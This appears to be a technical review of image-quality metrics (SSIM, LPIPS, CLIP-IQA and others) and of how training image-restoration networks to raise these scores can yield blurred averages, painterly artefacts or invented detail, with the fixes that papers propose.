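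The analysis also collects cases in which SSIM scores don't match what people see. Many involve dark areas, because the luminance term depends on relative brightness. A black patch and one at grey level 2 look the same to most people but score only 0.62, while white and a light grey at level 200 are easy to tell apart but score 0.97. Programs often convert images to greyscale before computing SSIM, so visibly different colours can score about 0.99. A uniform grey patch scores close to zero against a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels, although a viewer may be unable to tell them apart from a normal distance. *Understanding SSIM* warns that, for reasons like these, training a network on SSIM can push it in the wrong direction.

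The constant $C_2$ keeps SSIM high when faint texture is lost. Suppose the true patch has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, as weak film grain or smooth skin might, and the output is flat. SSIM is then 58.5/62.5, or 0.94, so removing such texture lowers a network's score only slightly.

### Two possible textures

A restoration network often receives an input that several different sharp images could have produced. For example, two weaves of cloth may look identical after strong blurring. Suppose two textures are equally likely to be the original, and they have the same mean brightness, a variance of 400 each and no correlation with each other. Which output has the highest expected SSIM?

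If the network outputs one texture, it is right half the time, and it scores 1 when it is right. When it is wrong, the covariance is zero and SSIM is 58.5/(400 + 400 + 58.5), or 0.07. The expected score is therefore about 0.53.

The network could also average the two textures pixel by pixel. The average has a variance of 200 and a covariance of 200 with either texture, so SSIM is (400 + 58.5)/(400 + 200 + 58.5), or about 0.70, whichever texture is the true one. Averaging reduces the output's contrast, and raising that contrast by a factor of about 1.4 increases the score to 0.73.

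| Output | Expected squared error | Expected SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey at the right brightness | 400 | 0.13 |
| One of the two textures | 400 | 0.53 |
| Average of the two | 200 | 0.70 |
| Average with 1.4 times the contrast | about 230 | 0.73 |

The last row is the best that any output can do. To see why, consider an output that contains the first texture at strength $a$ and the second at strength $b$. Its expected SSIM is

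$$\frac{400(a+b)+58.5}{400(a^2+b^2)+458.5}$$

For any given contrast, $a^2+b^2$ is fixed, so $a+b$ is largest when $a=b$. Adding a pattern unrelated to either texture only makes the denominator bigger. The highest-scoring answer therefore overlays both weaves at equal strength and matches neither of the possible true images.

SSIM corrects one fault of squared error here. Squared error scores a flat grey patch and a sharp guess equally, while SSIM scores the sharp guess much higher. SSIM also favours restoring the lost contrast, which squared error penalises. The resulting picture is more vivid than the one that minimises squared error, but it still shows something that does not exist.

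The relative advantage of hedging grows with the number of possible textures. With ten equally likely textures, committing to one gives an expected SSIM of 0.16, averaging all ten gives 0.28, and raising the contrast of that average by a factor of 2.7 gives 0.37. Hedging gains little when the input contains good evidence for one texture. With two textures and 90% confidence in one, the best output contains a faint trace of the other and scores 0.912, against 0.907 for committing. The pressure to hedge is therefore strongest where the input contains the least information about the true image, as in fine texture under heavy blur or large enlargement.

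### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no full-reference metric can remove the problem in general. They define distortion as the average dissimilarity between the output and the true image, measured by any full-reference metric. They define perceptual quality, or realism, by how closely the distribution of outputs matches the distribution of natural images. If the two distributions are the same, even an ideal observer looking at a single output can do no better than chance at telling whether it is real.

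Let $X$ be the true image and $\hat X$ the restoration, and let $\Delta$ be the dissimilarity between the two. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images, $q$ the distribution of a method's outputs and $d$ a distance between distributions. The best realism that any method can reach at distortion $D$ or less is

$$P(D)=\min\big\{\,d(p,q)\;:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D\,\big\}$$

A lower $P$ means more realistic outputs. The theorem is that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, so allowing more distortion can improve realism but never worsen it. The curve is also convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as most common choices are. When the curve is convex, it is steepest at low $D$, where a small gain in accuracy reduces realism the most.

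For example, averaging the two textures gives the lowest possible squared error, 200, but none of the outputs is a real texture. Picking one at random gives perfectly realistic outputs and an error of 400, exactly double. Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the lowest squared error, a loss of about 3 decibels of PSNR. Drawing the output at random from the images that could explain the input, in proportion to their probability, always reaches this limit.

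For squared error the exact shape of the curve is known. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derived it, measuring realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far one collection of images must move to become the other. As *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) writes it,

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the lowest possible squared error and $P^*$ is how unrealistic the outputs are at that error. In the texture example, $D^*$ is 200 and $P^*$ is $\sqrt{200}$. Closing half of the realism gap raises the error only from 200 to 250, while closing all of it raises the error to 400. The best intermediate output blends the average with the random choice, so here it would be three parts one texture and one part the other.

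The theorem suggests one way that over-optimisation could arise in restoration. A poor system is far from the limit and can improve both accuracy and realism, so early in training a higher SSIM may well go with more natural pictures. Near the limit, any further gain in SSIM must reduce realism. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 methods for enlarging images, and none was both highly accurate and highly realistic. Among the methods closest to achieving both, the more accurate ones looked less natural, including when accuracy was measured by SSIM or by distances between neural-network features.

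The theorem covers only damage that destroys information, and it does not measure how steep the trade-off is. Blau and Michaeli found it milder for metrics that capture the content of images, so the choice of metric still matters. The factor of two holds for squared error but not necessarily for SSIM. Realism in their sense does not require faithfulness to the input, so a system that ignored its input and returned random photographs would be perfectly realistic. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) derives a similar trade-off from uncertainty. More realistic restorations come with greater uncertainty, which raises the squared error for unbiased estimators.

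The theorem also doesn't determine which side to prefer. Someone restoring a family photograph may want a crisp, plausible face. In medical imaging, accuracy may matter more, so an average of the possible images can be the right output, and a metric that favours it can be appropriate.

### Training 44 networks on 11 metrics

Ding, Ma and colleagues tested metrics by optimising for them and then asking people about the resulting pictures (*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, 2020).

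They began with a task that should be trivial. They took a photograph as the reference and started from either pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of the photograph. A program then changed the pixels of this starting image step by step to improve its score on a metric that compared it with the reference. Since the comparison is with the original photograph itself, an ideal metric would lead the program back to it.

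They tried 17 metrics, and the final image always scored much better than the starting one. Some metrics, including MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales), recovered the photograph. Many others produced an image that looked worse than the starting one, often with artefacts peculiar to that metric. Starting from the JPEG copy generally helped because it already had roughly the right brightness in each area.

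Ding and colleagues then kept 11 metrics and trained a separate network on each metric for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images fourfold and compressing them. This gave 44 networks. They first trained every network to minimise mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel differences, and then trained it further on its assigned metric. For one network in each task, that metric was also MAE.

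The optimisation worked in almost every case. On test images, 43 of the 44 networks had the best average score on the metric they were trained on. The exception was a deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE.

Twenty-five people compared the pictures in pairs, with the original photograph shown between them. The test used 20 photographs and 4,400 pairs, and at least five people judged each pair. In denoising, people preferred the results of MS-SSIM and MAE. In the other three tasks, they preferred those of LPIPS and DISTS. DISTS also compares neural-network features, but it tolerates swapping one patch of a texture, such as grass, for another.

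MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over MAE on any of the four tasks, even though it agrees much better with human ratings on the standard datasets. A study of this size could have missed a small difference but should have detected a large one. Several metrics that did very well on those datasets did worse than MAE. On TID2013, one of the datasets, VSI had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of ten metrics (0.90), and LPIPS had the second lowest (0.67). Yet training on LPIPS gave some of the best results, while training on VSI caused ringing (ripples alongside sharp edges).

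Choosing a metric by its correlation with ratings would therefore have picked the wrong one to train on. The artefacts help to explain why.

| Metric | What it compares | Typical artefact | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixel values | Blur | The safest output resembles an average of the possible images |
| MS-SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern at several scales | Blur, some colour errors | The same averaging; separate treatment of red, green and blue |
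| NLPD | Local contrast at several scales | Blur, a red tint after compression | As for MS-SSIM |
| CW-SSIM | Local patterns, allowing for small shifts | Blur, repeating patterns after compression | No specific diagnosis |
| FSIM, VSI | Edge strength along with other features | Ringing | Too much weight on edge strength |
| GMSD | Edge strength alone | Ringing, dark pictures | It ignores brightness |
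| MAD | Visible differences and simple statistics of filtered images | White dots | The statistics are too simple to register the dots |
| VIF | How much of the reference's information survives | Excessive contrast | It normalises by the reference's statistics and leaves out the output's |
| LPIPS | Neural-network features | Noise left in smooth areas | Noise resembles fine texture |
| DISTS | Texture and structure in neural-network features | Leftover noise; plausible detail that differs from the original | It resembles LPIPS and also tolerates substituted texture |

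Some of these artefacts don't appear in the datasets researchers used to validate the metrics. For example, those datasets had no photographs covered in MAD's white dots, because no ordinary camera or compression method produces them.

Ding and colleagues also compared each metric's ranking of the trained networks with a human ranking. LPIPS and DISTS had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with the human ranking in deblurring, enlargement and compression, while no other metric got above 0.60 in those tasks. These figures slightly overstate how well LPIPS and DISTS match human judgement, because nearly every metric ranked the network trained on it first, and people happened to like the networks trained on these two.

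All 44 networks learned by gradient descent through the metric, not by reinforcement learning. The image with the highest expected SSIM is the same under both methods, so reinforcement learning would also push a policy toward the double exposure if the policy can produce it. White dots and ripples may be harder for a policy to find by sampling. Ding and colleagues caution that the artefacts depend on the starting point, the network and the optimiser, and restoration systems trained by reinforcement learning need separate experiments.

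### Lost information and honest hedging

The failures in the recovery test and the blur in the trained networks have different causes. Most metrics convert each image into a set of features and compare those. If the conversion discards information, many different images have the same features as the reference, and they all get a perfect score.

GMSD, for example, compares edge strength across the image and reports the standard deviation of the mismatch. Darkening the whole picture by the same amount leaves the edges unchanged, so the score stays perfect. A large mismatch also gets a perfect score if it is the same size everywhere, because its standard deviation is zero. Since these wrong images score as well as the true photograph, an optimiser stops at whichever one it reaches first. Neural-network metrics give perfect scores to larger and stranger sets of wrong images. GTI-CNN, one of the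 metrics in the recovery test, shrinks the image in four stages and discards detail at each.

At least on greyscale images, SSIM equals 1 only if the two images are identical, so no other image can score as high as the reference itself. Ding and colleagues recommend this property for future metrics because it guarantees that images with nearly perfect scores look like the reference.

That guarantee holds only when the optimiser has access to the reference, as in the recovery test, where optimising MS-SSIM recovers the photograph. A restoration network receives only the damaged input, so it can only raise its average score over all the images that could have produced that input. In the texture example, each true texture scores 1 against itself, but the double exposure has the highest average score. Keeping all the information in the image rules out wrong images with perfect scores, but it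 does not reduce the uncertainty about which image is the original.

DISTS is an attempt to combine the strengths of the two groups in a metric that discards no information but tolerates harmless changes. It recovered the photograph and also accepts substituted texture. The same tolerance lets a network invent grass that was not in the original scene. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the goal is a faithful record or a pleasant picture.

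### SSIM and LPIPS on recent systems

Newer restoration systems have made the weaknesses of SSIM easier to see. Most of them use generative methods, either GANs, in which a second network learns to tell outputs from real photographs, or diffusion models. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such systems with older ones trained for low pixel error. The older systems had the highest PSNR and SSIM, but their outputs were badly over-smoothed in the paper's examples of buildings, faces and animal fur. The GAN results scored better than these on LPIPS, but they also scored better than the diffusion results, which had the most convincing detail. Almost all restoration papers still use PSNR and SSIM, and Yu and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for this, since automatic metrics are reproducible and take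 few resources to run, while human preferences are noisy.

*DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a larger scale, collecting human ratings for 14,000 enlarged images, 10,000 of them from diffusion-based systems. It then computed each metric's rank correlation with the ratings.

| Metric | Older systems | Diffusion-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.63 | 0.26 |
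| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| DISTS | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Median of all 51 metrics tested | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The people who rated the images did not see the original or the damaged input, so they could give a high rating to an attractive picture with the wrong windows on a building. SSIM would correctly give that picture a lower score, so some of its disagreement with the raters comes from errors they could not see. But no-reference metrics, which score the output alone, as the raters did, also lost much of their agreement with people. Agreement for Q-Align, the best of them on the older systems, fell from 0.81 to 0.42.

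SSIM and LPIPS are poor guides to appearance on these images, and in one test they were also poor at detecting invented detail, even though they compare the output with the truth. *HalluGen* (2025) tested whether metrics could separate restored images with hallucinated content from images without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SSIM scored 0.53 and LPIPS 0.42 on 300 annotated outputs from real restoration networks. On artificially made hallucinations, MS-SSIM scored 0.79 for one kind and 0.21 for another, so for the second kind it usually got the order wrong. SSIM averages over thousands of windows, so one false detail in a few of them can easily have little effect on the score.

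Even with conventional damage, images with the same SSIM can differ widely in quality. *Local SVD-Entropy Maps as a Complementary Structural Representation* (2026) shows two damaged versions of the same photograph that both have an SSIM of 0.934. People rated one 1.43 and the other 3.74 on a five-point scale. This pair was selected as an illustration, so it is not typical, but replacing the lower-rated image with the higher-rated one would not increase an SSIM reward.

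LPIPS did well in Ding and colleagues' study, but like other neural networks it is vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, which can make its scores wrong. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) cites several demonstrations of this. Training the metric on such attacks makes it more robust. An attack is a much more targeted search for errors than ordinary training, so these results show that the errors exist, but not that a restoration network would run into them.

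A metric's agreement with human ratings has also remained a poor guide to its usefulness in training. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built six versions of DISTS, each with a different neural network, and used each one to train a model that enlarges images. The version whose network had random, untrained weights agreed least with human ratings on every dataset.

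The random network worked surprisingly well as a training objective. The enlarger trained on it averaged 58.0 on four no-reference metrics, compared with 54.4 for the enlarger trained on a metric built on the image classifier ResNet-50 and 42.0 for the one trained on a metric built on CLIP. Training on pixel error alone gave 52.0, and the original photographs scored 64.4. Training on the network-based metrics alone also tended to leave checkerboard patterns in the images.

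The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues added an adversarial loss, a penalty from a second network that learns to distinguish the outputs from real photographs. The five metrics with trained networks then scored between 61.6 and 62.1, and the one with a random network fell to 55.7. The checkerboard patterns also largely disappeared. In Blau and Michaeli's terms, the added loss directly rewards realism, so the choice of full-reference metric matters less. But Zhang and colleagues judged the images with no-reference metrics instead of people, and those metrics cannot show whether the sharper detail is accurate.

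## What happens when restoration systems are trained to raise quality scores?

Training a restoration system on an image score can cause different errors depending on the kind of score. Full-reference metrics such as SSIM can favour an average of the possible images, because they penalise plausible detail that is slightly out of place. No-reference metrics such as CLIP-IQA can give invented detail as much credit as real detail. *RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in super-resolution, the task of enlarging small pictures, where no-reference metrics let a system "game the metric" with sharp artefacts, or even by changing who is in the picture.

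SSIM can score damaged faces higher than restored ones. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight existing restoration systems on faces with artificial blur, noise and compression. The damaged faces had an average SSIM of 0.699 with the true photographs, while the eight systems' outputs scored between 0.651 and 0.693. MUSIQ, a no-reference metric, gave the damaged faces 17 and the restorations between 69 and 74. If SSIM were the only reward, a system would get a higher reward for returning the damaged face unchanged than for restoring it as any of these eight do.

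### Which outputs does the metric have to rank?

*OARS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often various metrics agree with people's choices between enlarged images. It uses SRIQA-Bench, in which several systems enlarge the same 100 small images and people choose between pairs of results. A metric agrees with people when it gives the chosen image the higher score, so guessing would be right about half the time. Two of the paper's columns, "Reg" and "Gen", presumably refer to older regression-based systems, which minimise pixel error, and generative ones.

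| Metric | What it compares the output with | Older systems | Generative systems | All 5,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | True image | 83.0% | 45.3% | 37.4% |
| LPIPS | True image | 84.7% | 63.8% | 72.2% |
| DISTS | True image | 86.0% | 63.9% | 71.4% |
| A-FINE | True image | 83.3% | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| CLIP-IQA+ | Nothing | 80.3% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Q-Insight | Nothing | 88.0% | 71.0% | 78.8% |
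| COMPASS | Damaged input | 85.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |

SSIM matches people's choices on 83% of pairs of older outputs but only 45% of pairs of generative ones, slightly worse than guessing. Its overall agreement is lower than both figures, so it must be even lower on the remaining pairs, which compare an older output with a generative one. This is probably because people usually chose the sharper generative image, while the blurrier one had the higher SSIM.

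Whether SSIM is valid depends on the outputs it is used to rank. Older systems differ mainly in how much true detail they recover, and the output closest to the true image tends to look best. Generative systems nearly all produce sharp detail and differ in what they invent, so closeness to the true image is a poorer guide to how good an output looks. Reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs, so a metric that suits the starting model may not suit the trained one.

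COMPASS, the best metric overall, is Zhao and colleagues' own reward model. It may have had some advantage because its training labels relied on a comparison model trained on DiffIQA, a dataset from the same work as the benchmark.

### Rewarding CLIP-IQA

CLIP-IQA+ agreed with people on almost 80% of the pairs. Is a score of this kind good enough to train on? Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, used its close relative CLIP-IQA as the reward for three diffusion-based super-resolution systems, DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR, and tested each on four sets of real photographs. Their main runs used ReFL, which follows the reward's own gradient. They then repeated the training with a reward model of their own, FinPercep-RM. These are the results for DiT4SR on one test set, where LIQE is another no-reference metric:

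| Metric | Starting model | CLIP-IQA as reward | FinPercep-RM as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ | 68.1 | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| MANIQA | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| LIQE | 3.98 | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

Training with CLIP-IQA as the reward raised the CLIP-IQA score and made every other score worse for all three systems on all four test sets, though LPIPS was available for only two of the sets. The losses were modest, between 0.8 and 1.5 points on MUSIQ.

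Liu and colleagues' example pictures suggest that local artefacts and an unrealistic "painterly" appearance had raised the scores of systems trained on CLIP-IQA or MANIQA. Both metrics reduce a whole image to one number. In another example, both gave a subtly distorted image nearly the same score as the original, although people rated the two very differently.

To test whether the problem was specific to ReFL, which is not a policy gradient method, Liu and colleagues also trained DiT4SR with GRPO and with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. GRPO, which does reinforcement learning by sampling, produced the same pattern. On the test set used for this comparison, it raised CLIP-IQA from 0.578 to 0.589, a larger gain than ReFL's, but MANIQA fell from 0.632 to 0.602 and LIQE from 4.36 to 4.06, both larger falls than under ReFL.

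This is one of the clearest demonstrations of reward hacking in restoration, though the evidence comes from other automatic scores and selected pictures. Liu and colleagues' user study did not include the systems trained on CLIP-IQA, so it cannot show how much worse people would find their results.

### A reward model that locates defects

FinPercep-RM starts from CLIP-IQA's image encoder and adds a decoder that draws a defect map, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. High values mark areas that probably contain artefacts. The model then multiplies its deepest image features, $f$, by a resized copy of the map, $M$, and a small network turns the result into a score:

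$$S = \mathrm{MLP}\big(f \odot \mathrm{resize}(M)\big)$$

The score therefore depends directly on the map. A separate penalty for the worst defect worked less well.

To train the decoder, Liu and colleagues needed images with defects in known places. They collected good photographs, damaged them and restored them with several diffusion-based systems. They then cut regions out of the restorations and pasted them into the original photographs:

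$$I_{\text{mixed}} = m \odot I_{\text{restored}} + (1-m)\odot I_{\text{true}}$$

The mask $m$ is either a random shape or the outline of an object. The resulting 30,000 mixed images form a dataset called FGR-30k. The target for the defect map is a weighted sum of two differences between the mixed image and the original, one in pixel values and one in the features of DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. Training also requires the mixed image to score above the full restoration and below the original photograph. A last term keeps the scores of original photographs close to those that CLIP-IQA gave them, so that the scale doesn't drift.

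This means the reward model is trained using the true image but can score new outputs without one. It can learn to recognise typical artefacts, but a believable window in the wrong place is harder to detect because the output may show no sign of the mistake.

The stricter reward made training unstable. When Liu and colleagues used the complete reward model from the start, the reward oscillated and the system struggled to improve. They therefore began with plain CLIP-IQA, then switched to a version with a small decoder and later to larger versions. On the test set for this comparison, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score rose from 71.8 to 73.5 with the staged training but only to 72.0 without it. The gain in MANIQA was also about half as large without it.

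With the full method, all three systems improved on MUSIQ, MANIQA, LIQE and LPIPS wherever Liu and colleagues measured them. In five of the twelve combinations of system and test set, training on FinPercep-RM produced a higher CLIP-IQA score than training on CLIP-IQA. In those five cases, training directly on CLIP-IQA did not produce the highest CLIP-IQA scores possible, and reaching higher ones did not require the artefacts.

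People also preferred the improved DiT4SR to the original, choosing it for realism in 78.9% of comparisons and for fidelity in 76.8%. They favoured it over SeeSR, DiffBIR and DreamClear, another restoration system, on both criteria.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to CLIP-IQA's poor perception of local detail. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. FinPercep-RM has a defect map, but it was also trained on thousands of outputs of modern super-resolution systems. A reward model trained on the same images without the map might also have avoided some of the artefacts.

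### When all the quality scores rise

In the CLIP-IQA experiment, the problem showed up in the held-out metrics MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that one can't rely on held-out metrics to reveal such problems. They fine-tuned an image-editing model for super-resolution and then trained it further on different rewards. One reward was the estimated quality of the output minus that of the input, and another was RALI, a separate no-reference quality model. The complete COMPASS reward also includes an estimate of fidelity.

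| Reward | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.646 | 0.310 | 68.6 | 0.490 |
| Quality gain only | 0.604 | 0.344 | 71.8 | 0.560 |
| RALI | 0.528 | 0.378 | 71.0 | 0.540 |
| Complete COMPASS | 0.648 | 0.310 | 71.4 | 0.528 |

Rewarding quality gain alone produced the highest scores on MUSIQ, MANIQA and two other no-reference metrics that Zhao and colleagues report, none of which was part of the reward. Yet their example pictures from this system have severe artefacts and match the input poorly. Different no-reference metrics can evidently share a weakness, so a gain on several of them is weaker evidence of better quality than it seems.

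It is not certain that this is reward hacking. The fall in SSIM proves little by itself, since SSIM is worse than guessing at predicting people's choices between generative images. Some loss of accuracy is also expected as outputs become more realistic. The fall in LPIPS quality and the pictures make a stronger case, but Zhao and colleagues' user study did not include this system. The table does show that most of the rise in MUSIQ was possible without losing fidelity, because the complete reward achieved it.

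General-purpose rewards did no obvious damage, but the system learned little about super-resolution from them. When Zhao and colleagues trained on either HPSv2, a model of human preference for generated images, or Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model used as a judge, the quality scores barely changed. SSIM rose slightly with both.

The choice of which model to train also affected the results. Zhao and colleagues normally train a small set of additional weights on the original image editor and then add those weights to the super-resolution model. When they instead trained the super-resolution model directly, with the same rewards and stages, SSIM fell to 0.596. They take this as a sign that direct training is more susceptible to reward hacking.

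In a test of the finished system against its competitors, 27 expert researchers chose the best of several restorations for each of 12 images, judging both visual quality and consistency with the input. The system received 47.6% of the votes, and its closest competitor received 27.7%. That is a real improvement over the competing systems, but the study was small and its raters were specialists.

### A reward model for faces

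In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues built a reward model for restored faces. They damaged 19,590 face photographs and restored each one with each of three systems. Each original and its three restorations form six pairs, or 117,540 in total. Half of the pairs compare the original with a restoration, and the original always counts as better. The other half compare two restorations.

Three annotators labelled 3,600 pairs, prioritising realism, then natural detail, then consistency with a written description. A simple classifier trained on their choices labelled the remaining pairs of restorations, using only each image's SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS, MUSIQ, NIQE and CLIP-IQA scores. At least 55,000 of the roughly 59,000 comparisons between restorations therefore have labels predicted from existing metrics. If all six metrics miss a flaw, the reward model can't learn about it from the classifier's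 labels.

On 360 human-labelled pairs, the reward model agreed with the annotators 87.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for HPSv2, the model it started from. But it gave the damaged input faces a higher average score (0.340) than the outputs of any of the eight restoration systems (0.074 to 0.337). This is probably because its training pairs never included a damaged input. They did include many restorations ranked below a clean photograph, so the model may have learned to penalise signs of restoration.

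Wu and colleagues passed the reward model's gradient back through the last denoising step to the restoration system's weights. GRPO uses a policy gradient instead, so their results are an imperfect guide to what it would do with the same reward.

The paper describes two kinds of failure. In the more severe kind, all the faces have the same stylised, almost painted look, with sharp but exaggerated features. In the other, the faces have repeated blemishes (resembling acne in one comparison) or skin patterns, or look slightly uncanny despite being very smooth. Both kinds of faces had high rewards.

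The remedy is to keep training the reward model. After every ten updates of the restoration system, Wu and colleagues take its latest outputs, pair them with the true photographs, and train the reward model to score the photographs higher:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{\text{true}}}}{e^{s_{\text{true}}}+e^{s_{\text{restored}}}}$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score. If the system starts adding acne-like marks to faces because they get a high reward, the next updates train the reward model to score those faces lower. This resembles GAN training.

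An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, separates the effects in DiffBIR. The constraints in the second row reward closeness to the true image and keep the weights near their starting values. The landmark error measures how far facial features are from their true positions.

| Training | Landmark error (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
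| None (starting model) | 2.27 | 74.5 | 5.79 |
| Constraints only | 1.96 | 54.7 | 5.66 |
| Constraints and fixed reward model | 1.88 | 71.1 | 5.61 |
| Constraints and updated reward model | 1.86 | 74.8 | 5.85 |

The constraints alone put the facial features in better places but left the faces far too smooth. Adding a fixed reward model restored most of the detail, though both quality scores stayed below those of the starting model. Updating the reward model raised both scores slightly above the starting model's, and the acne-like marks disappeared from the example. With OSEDiff, another restoration system, updating the reward model raised MUSIQ from 70.0 to 75.2.

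The ablation is good evidence that updating helped, but weaker evidence of how common the failures were, because Wu and colleagues give examples but no count. They also mention that the penalty on changed weights and a smaller weight on the reward can reduce the problem.

The complete method improved DiffBIR's SSIM from 0.678 to 0.704 and its PSNR by 0.9 decibels. OSEDiff gained about 1 decibel of PSNR but lost a little SSIM. DiffBIR's LPIPS also improved, but training had optimised that score directly.

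### Tying the policy to the true face

*LRPO* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same lead author's next system, did use a policy gradient. It trained DiffBIR with a version of GRPO, drawing nine restorations of each damaged face. The reward weighted the earlier face reward model at 0.3, CLIP-IQA at 0.1, LPIPS at 0.3, and agreement with the true photograph's coarse structure at 0.3.

Standard GRPO penalises distance from the starting model, flaws included. LRPO replaces this penalty with one that pulls the policy toward the true face. For the true photograph, one can calculate what the image should look like at each noise level of the diffusion process. During the last five denoising steps, LRPO adds a penalty proportional to

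$$\frac{\lVert x^{\text{true}}_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ is the centre of the policy's prediction for the next step, $x^{\text{true}}_{t-1}$ is the noisy version of the true face at that step, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of randomness. Minimising this makes the true face more likely under the policy, hence the "likelihood regularisation" in the method's full name. The earlier steps are free of the penalty so that the policy can still explore different restorations.

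Without this term, SSIM was 0.681 instead of 0.702, and Wu and colleagues show outputs with what they call "fantasy-like textures". They present the term as protection against reward hacking. The pictures support this, but the average scores do not show that the reward made the system worse. Even without the term, SSIM was slightly above the starting model's 0.678, and the landmark error was lower. Plain GRPO with neither penalty raised SSIM to 0.685, and adding the standard penalty lowered it to 0.675.

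CLIP-IQA rose from 0.720 to 0.806 in the complete system, by far the largest relative gain among the no-reference metrics. This is weak evidence of better pictures because CLIP-IQA was part of the reward. MUSIQ, which was not part of the reward, rose from 74.5 to 75.2.

The human comparison is more convincing. Twelve people compared LRPO's and DiffBIR's restorations of 100 faces, with the true photograph in view. They chose LRPO for fidelity 61.9% of the time and for realism 72.4% of the time. Because they could see the true face, an attractive restoration that looked like someone else would have had less of an advantage than in an ordinary preference test. LRPO still produced artefacts on unusual objects such as jewellery.

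### Why a quality score can improve accuracy

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards and found distance from the true image the least useful, although it seems the natural choice if a restoration should match that image. The others were CLIP-IQA and two scores from multimodal language models, Q-Align and DeQA-Score. The table shows DiffBIR's results on real low-light photographs. FID compares the set of outputs with a set of real images, and lower is better.

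| Training | PSNR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.9 | 0.717 | 88.6 |
| More supervised training on hard images | 17.4 | 0.720 | 80.7 |
| Reward: distance from the true image | 18.5 | 0.728 | 81.2 |
| Reward: CLIP-IQA | 21.5 | 0.725 | 70.8 |
| Reward: Q-Align | 22.0 | 0.732 | 66.9 |
| Reward: DeQA-Score | 22.1 | 0.744 | 64.6 |

Rewarding DeQA-Score, which rates an image without using the true image, brought the outputs much closer to the true image. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier supervised training, which had already minimised the distance from the true image. A reward based on that distance mostly repeated the same objective, and its reward curve fluctuated instead of rising steadily. DeQA-Score gave the system a new way to improve images that had stopped getting better.

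Their method also keeps supervised training going. For each image in a batch, it computes the error $e_i$ and sets a weight

$$w_i=\frac{e_i}{\max_j e_j}$$

Reinforcement learning gets the weight $w_i$, and supervised training gets $1-w_i$. If three images have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the values of $w_i$ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The model learns only from the quality score on the worst image in the batch, and mainly from the true image on those it already restores well. Removing these weights reduced PSNR from 22.1 to 20.9.

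This may be why CLIP-IQA helped here but did harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it was the only reward. The tasks also differ. A low-light photograph that remains too dark is both unattractive and inaccurate, so making it look better can easily make it more accurate. On artificially darkened photographs, DeQA-Score's advantage over the distance reward was much smaller (21.3 against 20.9 decibels), and CLIP-IQA slightly lowered SSIM.

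Xu and colleagues assume that quality models of this kind give high scores only to images that resemble real, good photographs, but the painterly outputs in the CLIP-IQA experiment show that this is not true of all quality metrics. Xu and colleagues' method still produced strong results. On low-light images, it beat the same amount of extra supervised training for all eight restoration systems they tried, and it also improved rain removal and deblurring. They then labelled the quality of new outputs, retrained the quality model and trained on it again, which raised PSNR on the real low-light photographs to 23.4.

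### SSIM as a reward in 2026

In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair damaged images before answering questions about them. They first trained it to restore images in the ordinary way. They then used Flow-GRPO with two rewards, SSIM itself and the CLIP similarity between the repaired and true images, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the last stage, the model learned to answer questions from the damaged and repaired images together.

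With SSIM as the only reward, PSNR rose from 20.9 to 21.5 decibels and SSIM rose from 0.614 to 0.631, while LPIPS fell from 0.344 to 0.330 (lower is better). In Tang and colleagues' example pictures, this reward sharpened edges and text. With CLIP similarity as the only reward, SSIM was nearly as high, at 0.629, and LPIPS was slightly better, at 0.323. Using both rewards gave the best result on all three metrics.

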